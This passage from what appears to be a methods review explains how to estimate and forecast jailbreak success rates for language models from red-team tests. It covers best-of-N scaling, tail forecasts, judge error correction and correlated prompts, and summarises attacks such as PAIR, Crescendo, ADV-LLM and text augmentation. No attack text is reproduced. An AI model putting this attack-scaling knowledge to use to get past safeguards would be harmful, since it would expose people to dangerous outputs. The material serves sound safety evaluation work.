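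The variance-adaptive intervals contained the true value in every run. Each combination had only 15 to 30 runs, too few to confirm 95% coverage, so the evidence for coverage is the theorem. Ye also tested a plug-in bootstrap, which treats observed rates as exact and resamples the problems. Its coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of the 135 combinations, mostly those with 32 attempts.

The second test used stored results from language models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. Ye treated the share of correct answers to each problem as its true p, then repeatedly drew 32, 128 or 512 answers at random. The table gives the median width of the 95% intervals, in percentage points, for 1,022 combinations of problem and model. The Berk-Jones column shows results for F-localization with a band like Owen's.

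| Attempts | δ | Variance-adaptive | Berk-Jones | AMARI | Plug-in bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.01 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 24.5 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 0.01 | 5.7 | 10.2 | not run | 4.2 |
| 512 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 9.9 | not run | 4.9 |

The bootstrap intervals are short because they don't account for the noise in the observed rates. When Ye ran the same test separately for each of the eight pairs of model and problem set, the bootstrap's lowest coverage was 0% with 32 attempts, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512.

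AMARI was narrower than the variance-adaptive method in every row where Ye ran it. In the simulations, AMARI was narrower in 38 of 45 combinations with 32 attempts, 20 of 45 with 128 and none of the 15 with 512. Before running the main comparisons, Ye set a rule for claiming that the variance-adaptive method was narrower, and the method didn't meet it against AMARI. AMARI's coverage never fell below 96% in a larger check with 500 runs per combination. A tester with one target chosen in advance and a few dozen attempts per prompt would probably do better with AMARI. The variance-adaptive method suits a tester who wants many targets or a guarantee that doesn't depend on large samples.

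The margins in Ye's method are also wider than they need to be. In 100,000 simulated tests for each of a range of distributions, the true distribution violated the method's constraints at most 0.2% of the time, although the method allows 5%.

The method doesn't help a red team that wants to make claims about new prompts. Ye has to add a further margin for the draw of new problems, which brings the typical width to 15 points with 1,000 problems and 128 attempts. The best ordinary F-localization had a width of 11 points, and AMARI had a width of 6.5. Even for a fixed set, red teams may gain less than Ye did, because the advantage was smallest for simulated distributions in which many problems had success rates close to, but not at, zero. Freenor and colleagues' attacks may well have such a distribution, since most had success rates near zero.

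### What n attempts cannot reveal

With two attempts per prompt, the counts determine only the averages of p and p². With n attempts, they determine only the averages of p, p², …, p^n, which are the first n moments of F. This is because the probability of exactly c successes in n attempts is a constant times p^c(1 − p)^(n−c), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. Two distributions with the same first n moments therefore give the same expected share of prompts with each count, and no number of prompts can distinguish them.

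With one attempt per prompt, the counts depend only on the average of p, which is why the uniform and all-or-nothing systems looked identical. Two attempts are enough to distinguish them, because the counts then also depend on the average of p², which is 0.0016 in the uniform system and 0.04 in the all-or-nothing one. Each system's distribution is the only one with its averages of p and p², because if the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, p is the same for every prompt, and if it equals the average of p itself, every p is 0 or 1.

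Most distributions are harder to identify. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) construct one that produces exactly the same counts over 64 attempts as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The two densities differ by a polynomial of degree 65 whose product with any lower power of p averages to zero. Yet the uniform distribution has five times as large a share of units with p below a very small threshold.

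Tian and colleagues showed that, for any method and any number of units, there are distributions for which the expected area between the estimated curve and F is more than 1/(4n), where n is the number of attempts per unit. This bound is 0.025 with 10 attempts and 0.005 with 50. Since the harm rate is also an area, 0.025 is more than half the 4% harm rate in the running example. These are worst cases, and the error for a particular distribution can be much smaller.

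The upper limit on the share of prompts with p above zero is 100% whenever the source could contain prompts with a tiny but nonzero p. If a prompt never succeeded, its p may be zero or one in a billion, and we can't tell which with any feasible number of attempts. The lower limit can be informative, because a prompt that succeeded even once must have p above zero, if the judge was right. In the 200-prompt example, at least 20% of the tested prompts have p above zero, and the corrected band's lower limit for the share in the source is 10.4%.

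Basu and colleagues found the same one-sidedness in data on 844 cancer patients. Surgeons had removed some lymph nodes near each patient's tumour and counted how many were malignant. The 90% interval for the share of patients whose cancer had not spread to the nodes ran from 0% to 42%. The data could show that the cancer had spread to the nodes in at least 58% of patients, but not that any patient's nodes were free of it.

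The share of prompts above a threshold is much easier to estimate when the threshold is well away from zero. Ye analysed a model's answers to 1,060 mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each. The interval for the share of problems with p of at least one half was fairly narrow, at 56.9% to 65.3%, because only 6% of the problems had between 54 and 74 successes. In the same data, the interval for the share with p above zero was 89.1% to 100%. Data of this kind does not support a claim that some share of prompts "can never work", though it may support a claim that few prompts work more than 1% of the time.

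### Splitting a budget between prompts and attempts

More prompts reduce sampling error, and more attempts per prompt reveal more of F's shape. Singh and Singh stress that neither can substitute for the other. The best split between prompts and attempts per prompt depends on which thresholds the tester cares about.

In an example source, 80% of prompts have p = 0, 12% have p = 0.02, 4% have p = 0.14 and 4% have p = 0.80. The table gives the upper limits from the corrected constant-width band for four ways of dividing 10,000 attempts, assuming the counts match their expected values.

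| Prompts × attempts | Share with p ≥ 0.02 | Share with p ≥ 0.10 | Share with p ≥ 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 100% | 54% | 11% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 73% | 21% | 9% |
| 200 × 50 | 40% | 21% | 14% |
| 100 × 100 | 37% | 23% | 18% |
| True share | 20% | 8% | 4% |

For prompts that work at least half the time, ten attempts each are plenty, and any further attempts are better used on more prompts. For a threshold of 2%, the confidence limits keep improving up to about 100 attempts per prompt. A rough rule is to make 3/t attempts per prompt, where t is the lowest threshold of interest, so that a prompt with a success rate of t has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This rule gives 30 attempts for a threshold of 10% and 300 for 1%.

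The rule also helps compare Freenor and colleagues' 384 attacks, run 50 times each, with the alternative of 738 attacks run 26 times each. The larger set gives a narrower band, so it would have been better for studying attacks that often work. But an attack with no successes in 26 attempts may have p as high as 10.9%, compared with 5.8% after 50, so the smaller set would have been better for studying attacks that rarely work.

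Ye gives an example where adding attempts per problem is far more efficient than adding problems. The aim was to detect a difference of 2.5 points between two models in the average of min(p/0.01, 1), starting from 1,060 problems with 128 attempts each. Ye estimates that 512 attempts per problem would be enough, as would doubling both the number of problems and the attempts per problem. Either option would take four times as many attempts in total as the original test. With attempts fixed at 128 per problem, the test would need 16 times as many problems.

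Prompts often cost more than attempts. If writing one prompt costs as much as 100 attempts, the 200 × 50 test costs as much as 30,000 attempts and the 1,000 × 10 test as much as 110,000. The larger test lowers the upper limit for the 0.50 threshold from 14% to 9%, but raises the limit for the 0.02 threshold from 40% to 73%. Few testers would pay nearly four times as much for the larger test unless they cared only about the most reliable attacks. By contrast, seven or eight attempts per prompt were best at the same prices for a tester who wants only the average.

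The tester should fix the number of attempts before starting. If the tester stops testing a prompt once it succeeds, or gives extra attempts to prompts that look promising, the number of attempts depends on the results, and the binomial formula for P_k(p) no longer describes the counts. Singh and Singh point out that a tester who allocates attempts this way needs a model of the whole procedure. A simpler way to save money is to try every prompt a few times and give many more attempts to a subset chosen at random, without looking at the results. The random subset gives a valid corrected band on its own, and the full set gives a more precise estimate of the mean.

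## Predicting success when attackers try many times

An attacker with a script can try one prompt a thousand times, but few testers can afford that for every prompt, so they have to predict the result from fewer attempts. Averaging each prompt's chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N, over the source gives the best-of-N rate:

R_N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N].

If N is no larger than n, the number of attempts per prompt, the tester doesn't need to forecast. For a prompt with c successes, the chance that N attempts picked at random from the n include a success is 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this chance over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of R_N whatever the shape of F. In the 200-prompt example, the estimated best-of-10 rate is 9.7%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling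 in Large Language Models* that this estimator is undefined once N exceeds n.

For larger N, the naive method puts each prompt's observed rate into the formula. For 1,000 attempts in the example, it predicts 20%, because the 40 prompts that have already succeeded would almost certainly succeed again and the other 160 have an observed rate of zero. But if those 160 prompts each had p = 0.001, the results of 50 attempts would look almost the same. Each of them would then have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts, and the best-of-1,000 rate would be 71%.

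### The part of F that matters

The best-of-N rate can also be written in terms of F:

R_N = 1 − ∫ F(t) × N(1 − t)^(N−1) dt, integrated from t = 0 to 1.

The integral is a weighted average of F(t), with about 95% of the weight on t below 3/N. A forecast for 1,000 attempts therefore depends almost entirely on F(t) for t between 0 and 0.003. Fifty attempts per prompt give little information about that range. In the example, the corrected band allowed anything from 0% to 75% of prompts to have p above 0.01.

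Any forecast far beyond n depends on an assumption about the shape of F near zero. If F(t) grows in proportion to t^α there, the share of prompts that never succeed in N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this to explain why the average chance of continued failure over many prompts follows a power law, even though the chance for any single prompt falls exponentially, and so much faster, with the number of attempts. The slow decline comes from the prompts with very small p.

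### SABER

Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER, for scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk. It assumes that p follows a single Beta distribution, in which one parameter, α, controls the shape near 0 and another, β, controls the shape near 1. For large N, the best-of-N rate is then approximately

R_N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. This takes account of the noise in the observed rates, which the naive method ignores.

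The version that performed best in most tests is anchored to the observed best-of-n rate. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the one for n attempts cancels the factor with the gamma functions and leaves

R_N ≈ 1 − (1 − R_n) × (n/N)^α.

With α = 0.37, for example, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of prompts that have never succeeded by 10^(−0.37), or about 0.43.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. They combined three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges into 12 set-ups, and made 10,000 attempts per request in each. The attacks rewrite the request at random on every attempt, so p is defined per request, as an average over rewrites. With 100 attempts per request, the anchored forecast of the best-of-1,000 rate had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with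 12.04 for the naive method. The largest error was 6 points. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety test.

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the number of attempts, N. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack succeeded more often than text augmentation, which scrambles the letters of the request. By 15 attempts, text augmentation succeeded more often. The fitted distributions for HarmBench's own judge show why the order changed.

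| | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Fitted β | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Mean of p in the fitted distribution | 27% | 15% |
| Share of requests with p below 0.001, as fitted | 26% | 11% |
| Measured best-of-1,000 rate | 75% | 93% |

ADV-LLM works very well on some requests and almost never on others, so repeating it helps less. A developer who compared the two attacks on single attempts would prepare for the wrong one if real attackers try many times.

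A fitted α applies only to the combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests used to measure it. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* compares the distribution of per-prompt success probabilities for a small Llama model with and without an injected attack, and finds that the attack changes the edge of the distribution that determines success over many attempts. A tester therefore can't use an α measured on plain requests to forecast an attack's success.

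### What the Beta assumption buys

Without any assumption about F, the best-of-N rate for N above n must satisfy

R_n ≤ R_N ≤ 1 − (1 − R_n)^(N/n).

The lower limit applies if every prompt that can ever succeed has already done so, and the upper limit applies if all prompts have the same p. If the best-of-50 rate in the source were exactly 20%, the best-of-1,000 rate could be anywhere from 20% to 98.8%. With 200 prompts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band puts the best-of-50 rate between 10.4% and 29.6%, which widens the best-of-1,000 range.

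The table compares these limits with the two forecasts for the 200-prompt example. Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts gives α = 0.049 and β = 1.06.

| Attempts | Naive forecast | Anchored Beta forecast, with 95% interval | No assumption about F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 23% (22% to 24%) | 10% to 50% |
| 200 | 20% | 25% (23% to 27%) | 10% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 31% (27% to 35%) | 10% to 99.9% |

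The naive forecast for 100 attempts is lower than the 20% already observed after 50, so it is wrong. The Beta forecast avoids that problem, and its interval for 1,000 attempts is only eight percentage points wide, compared with 90 for the assumption-free range.

Most of that precision comes from the assumption. The interval uses Feng and colleagues' formula for the anchored forecast, which allows for error in α but treats the observed 20% as exact and the Beta shape as correct. If the 160 unsuccessful prompts had p = 0.001, the true rate would be 71%, far outside the interval. Feng and colleagues also provide software that produces forecasts with confidence intervals, which users could easily mistake for the whole uncertainty.

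Testers can compare the fitted distribution with the counts to check the fit. In the example, the fitted Beta distribution predicts about eight prompts with exactly one success, but the tester found 24, so the model is wrong. In Feng and colleagues' checks, the Beta distribution passed in nine of 12 set-ups. It clearly failed in two, but the forecasts there were still within 2.3 points. The set-up with the 6-point error was borderline. The result of the check is therefore not a precise guide to the forecast's accuracy.

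A check on 50 attempts per prompt also cannot distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.001. The Beta distribution gives no prompt a p of exactly zero, so its forecast success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a share π of prompts can never succeed, the true rate levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model that includes π, but π is hard to estimate for the same reason.

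A more direct check is to pick some prompts at random and keep trying each one until it succeeds or reaches 1,000 attempts. With 40 prompts, the margin of error would be roughly 14 points, which is too wide to confirm the 31% forecast precisely but narrow enough to distinguish it from 71%.

### Other evidence on repeated attempts

Kazdan and colleagues separately tested the same Beta model on stored results with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The data included harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming problems. Their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those from two older methods. One of these fits a straight line to the best-of-k rates for small k on logarithmic scales and extends it, which sometimes produced predicted success rates above 100%. The other fits a Beta distribution to grouped observed rates, and its forecasts for large numbers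 of attempts were consistently too low.

The straight-line fit is unreliable partly because its points are not independent, since they all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at large N. If the share of prompts that still fail is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, a short test mainly measures the first term, but the second determines the long-run rate.

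The comparison did not isolate the benefit of the Beta fit, because Kazdan and colleagues also allocated attempts differently. Their method always tries a prompt with the fewest successes so far, while the older methods gave every prompt the same number of attempts. Choosing the next prompt based on earlier results would invalidate the corrected band but not the Beta fit, because the likelihood of the counts depends on α and β in the same way however the tester chose, as long as the choice used only past results. Kazdan and colleagues warn that if the Beta shape is wrong, the forecast would not converge to the true rate even with unlimited attempts.

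In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure small values of p directly instead of assuming a shape. They began with 313 plain harmful requests and compared one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Harmful on the single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
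|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 attempts per request, but less safe beyond that. All five models are small and open, but the same problem could arise in any comparison based on a few attempts.

To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by

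(probability under the original model)/(probability under the altered model).

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a success. The average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of the original p. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary attempts, and 500 samples were enough to estimate values of p around 0.0001.

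Instead of an assumption about F, this method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. The estimate can also be poor if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer the original would give. A tester can check for this on a few requests by making many ordinary attempts, as Angell and colleagues did.

### More prompts instead of more attempts

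Attackers can also switch to a new prompt after each failure. If they draw prompts independently from the source and try each one once, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)^N, where μ is the average harm rate. For a given μ, the shape of F doesn't matter. With an average harm rate of 4%, 100 attempts on different prompts have a 98% chance of at least one success, but the assumption-free limit for 100 attempts on one randomly drawn prompt in the example was at most 50%.

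The shape of F matters again if a developer wants to know how dangerous the worst of M new prompts will be. The chance that at least one of them has p above a threshold t is 1 − F(t)^M, which depends on F near its upper end. Suppose none of 200 tested prompts is above the threshold. Owen's band still allows up to 2.7% of the source's prompts to be above it, so the chance of finding at least one among 100 new prompts could be anywhere from 0% to 94%.

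Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, narrow this range with an assumption about the upper tail. They call p the elicitation probability and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts estimated to score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which these points lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score that one prompt in M will exceed.

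Suppose one prompt in 100 has p above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.01. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is p = 0.05 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and p = 0.13 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. They could compute this probability without sampling answers.

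| | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which is useful for such a rare event, but the other 28% of forecasts missed by more. The probability of one sentence can also be far below the probability of harm, because the model could give the same instructions in other words.

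A smaller experiment came closer to an ordinary red-team test. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. The forecasts of the highest p were off by 17 percentage points on average and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

In these experiments, Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

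### When the straight line fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same method on real user prompts labelled as toxic. They based the score on the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all 11 open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

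They separate the error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores affects every forecast, and with ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high. This may help explain why only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way. The most troublesome error comes from rare kinds of prompt that the test missed, which always make the forecast too low.

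In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from a much stronger attack than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of the strong ones, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, a line through the ordinary prompts' scores gives no information about the strong ones.

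A tester can check for curvature by fitting the line to a random tenth of the prompts and seeing whether it predicts the highest scores in the rest. The same check may reveal a rare kind of prompt if the full set includes one. If the set includes none, the data cannot show that the kind is missing. A kind that makes up 1% of the source has a 13% chance of being absent from a set of 200 prompts.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case, using their direct estimates of p. They split 7,725 rewrites of harmful requests at random, and estimates from 30% of them predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and could contain rewrites of the same requests.

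Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the line fits better. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They warn that training a model on a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so testers should also use measurements that were not used in training.

### Attacks that must work every time

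Some attackers need a prompt that works reliably, for instance to sell it or build it into a product. The chance that a randomly drawn prompt succeeds on all of k attempts is E[p^k], which depends mainly on prompts with p close to 1. For k up to n, a tester can estimate it without assumptions by averaging C(c, k)/C(n, k) over prompts. In the 200-prompt example, 9.7% of prompts would succeed at least once in ten attempts, but only 0.3% would all ten times. In the all-or-nothing system, both rates would be 4%.

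*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes reporting this kind of consistency. It counts a prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict on all k evaluations. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the PAIR attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

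The decline came from the judge, however. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, the success rate was the same for k = 1 and k = 10 in every combination. For another attack, Crescendo, the ten-evaluation rate was 32% with a highly random judge and 86% with a non-random one. These figures therefore measure how consistently the judge labels borderline answers rather than estimating E[p^k] for the model being attacked. They are also imprecise because the evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points.

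To measure how reliably a prompt works, a tester needs a new answer from the model on every attempt and a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Monteuuis and colleagues come closer to meeting these requirements when they select attacks, running each candidate prompt up to ten times and keeping it only if every answer is judged harmful. This raised the success rate over ten later evaluations by 12 to 30 points compared with accepting a prompt after one success.

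## Checking for wrong verdicts and related prompts

A band can be badly wrong if the judge gives wrong verdicts or if the prompts are related, since 200 related prompts can carry far less information than 200 independent draws. The band's width does not reflect either problem, because the formulas in the earlier sections use only the counts of successes and the number of prompts.

### What judge errors do to the distribution

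A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. If both are the same for every prompt, a prompt with success probability p gets a harmful verdict with probability

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the same formula for the average harm rate. Prompts that never work appear to succeed at the FPR, and prompts that always work appear to succeed at the TPR. Wrong verdicts therefore raise the low end of the distribution and narrow its range.

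False positives distort low success rates the most. If the FPR is 1% and the errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail at least once in 50 attempts on 39% of prompts, because 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39. In the 200-prompt example, 24 prompts had exactly one success. An FPR of about 0.25% could produce all 24 from prompts that never work.

If a prompt rarely works, most of its apparent successes are false. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, 99% of the harmful verdicts are right for a prompt with p = 0.5, but only 8% are right for one with p = 0.001. Tests of mathematics and programming show the same pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds that false positives are more common among problems that needed more attempts to get a passing answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that its false positives came largely from programming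 tasks with poor automatic tests.

A simple precaution is to require two successes per prompt, as *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) does when checking results for image generators. With 50 attempts per prompt and independent errors at a rate of 1%, this lowers the share of prompts that wrongly appear to work from 39% to 9%. The requirement also misses real weaknesses, since a prompt with p = 0.02 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice.

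*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected for false positives and still found that repeated attempts succeeded much more often than single ones, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers.

### Correcting with human labels

Solving the formula for the true harm rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

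true rate = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. People label a sample of answers, and the judge's verdicts on the same answers give estimates of the TPR and FPR. The variance of the corrected rate r is approximately

[Var(observed rate) + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/h₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/h₁]/(TPR − FPR)²,

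where h₀ and h₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled. More automated verdicts reduce only the first term, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

Suppose that in the 200-prompt example, people label 200 answers as harmless and 100 as harmful, and the judge had marked 2 of the harmless ones and 90 of the harmful ones as harmful. The corrected harm rate is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.89 = 3.4%. Its margin is 1.5 points for the tested prompts, up from 0.2, and 2.9 points for new prompts, up from 2.2. These margins are rough because they depend on just two false positives. An exact 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, and at 3.6%, false positives would account for nearly all of the observed 4%.

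In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate. Corrected intervals based on 200 labels contained it about 95% of the time.

When harm is rare, most of the labels should go to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues' approximation for the best ratio of harmless to harmful labels is

(1/observed rate − 1) × √[FPR/(1 − TPR)],

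which is 7.6 in the example. The tester could also skip the judge and use the labels to measure harm directly. By Lee and colleagues' formula for large samples, if the true harm rate is 4% and the TPR is 90%, calibrating a judge is more precise only if its FPR is below about 2.7%. On a collection of paired chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

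If the TPR and FPR are known, the tester can easily correct the whole band. The share of prompts with p at most t equals the share with q at most FPR + (TPR − FPR)t, so the tester reads the band at that point, which is 0.455 for t = 0.5 in the example. If the TPR and FPR are uncertain, the tester computes the lowest and highest values this point could have, then reads the lower curve at the lowest value and the upper curve at the highest. The corrected band has at least 95% confidence if the original band has 97.5% confidence and the limits on the TPR and FPR hold jointly with 97.5% confidence. When harm rates are estimated from few attempts, the tester makes the same correction in the linear program by replacing P_k(p) with P_k(q).

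### Errors that repeat on the same prompt

Judge errors are often not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again, and that other judges tend to accept it too. If a model answers a prompt similarly each time, the judge may make the same mistake on most of the answers.

An average FPR of 1% could then mean that the judge is always wrong about 1% of prompts and always right about the rest. A perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 1% of prompts instead of 39%, but it would appear to fail every time on those prompts. The correction for the average still works if people label a random sample of answers, but the correction for the distribution fails because it leaves those prompts at the top of the scale, where they look the most dangerous.

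This may be happening in the example, where 80% of prompts had no harmful verdict in 50 attempts. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, we would expect at most 61%. Either the labelled sample overstated the FPR or the errors are concentrated on certain prompts.

An FPR of 1% means about 100 false verdicts in 10,000 attempts. If 15 of a prompt's 40 apparent successes were false, it really succeeded 25 times, or in half its attempts. The 100 false verdicts could therefore explain why six of the eight prompts seem to work 80% of the time rather than half. The easiest check is for a person to read a few answers from each of the eight prompts. Five answers each would take only 40 labels.

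Running the same judge again can reveal its random errors, but not a bias that stays the same each time. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a study of machine-written exam questions, repeated judging changed the verdict on 2.6% to 6.6% of items, depending on question type.

Adding other judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to roughly k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which did not use harm data, found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer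 than one such item.

### Two audits of red-team judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers to adversarial prompts. The researchers ran five attacks, including plain requests, on four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had marked as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. By the paper's counts, only 1,437, or 22%, were really harmful. (It prints the figure as 78%, but also reports that most labels were at the harmless end of the scale.)

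Four other judges then classified a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cut-off score did not help much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

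These results are less general than the title suggests. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. The study measures StrongREJECT's precision, the share of answers it marked as harmful that really were, but not its TPR or FPR. Precision depends on how common harm is, so a value from one attack may be wrong for another. Lee and colleagues' correction works even if the harm rate differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

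The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, this moved an attack that tries many random variations of each request from first place to last. They recommend collecting several harmful verdicts for each request. If precision is 22% and the judge's errors are independent, five harmful verdicts have a 71% chance of including at least one real success. The chance is lower if the judge tends to repeat the same error.

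In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs collections of attacks and reports a success rate for each collection. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and got about 23,000 answers. They then compared the verdicts of Garak's built-in judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, with those of the language model Grok-4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

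GPT-5.2, another language model, supplied reference verdicts for the 22 categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with these verdicts 89% of the time and the built-in judges 72%, although the built-in judges agreed more often in four categories. Support for using GPT-5.2 as the reference comes from a small human check, in which it agreed with one person, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 answers.

Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the judge. This figure is the share of answers on which Grok-4.1 and the reference disagreed in the category where they disagreed most. Their success rates can't differ by more than that, and they differ by less if false positives and false negatives cancel. The figure leaves out sampling error and errors in the reference, so it is not a confidence interval.

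A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the error in a harm rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false positives than false negatives on the first system and more false negatives than false positives on the second. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the two error rates separately. Estimating them for each category of harm takes many labels. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes its 200 human-checked answers as too few for most categories in its safety test.

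### Prompts from the same template or person

Prompts made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, as do rewrites of the same request. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found that none reported how strongly such results were correlated.

The usual adjustment divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of prompts per template and ρ is now the correlation between prompts from the same template. For 200 prompts from 20 templates with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective number of prompts for estimating the mean is 200/5.5, or about 36. In the running example, the margin for new prompts would grow from 2.2 to 5.1 points. Writing more prompts per template would hardly help, because with 20 templates the effective number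 cannot exceed 20/0.5 = 40.

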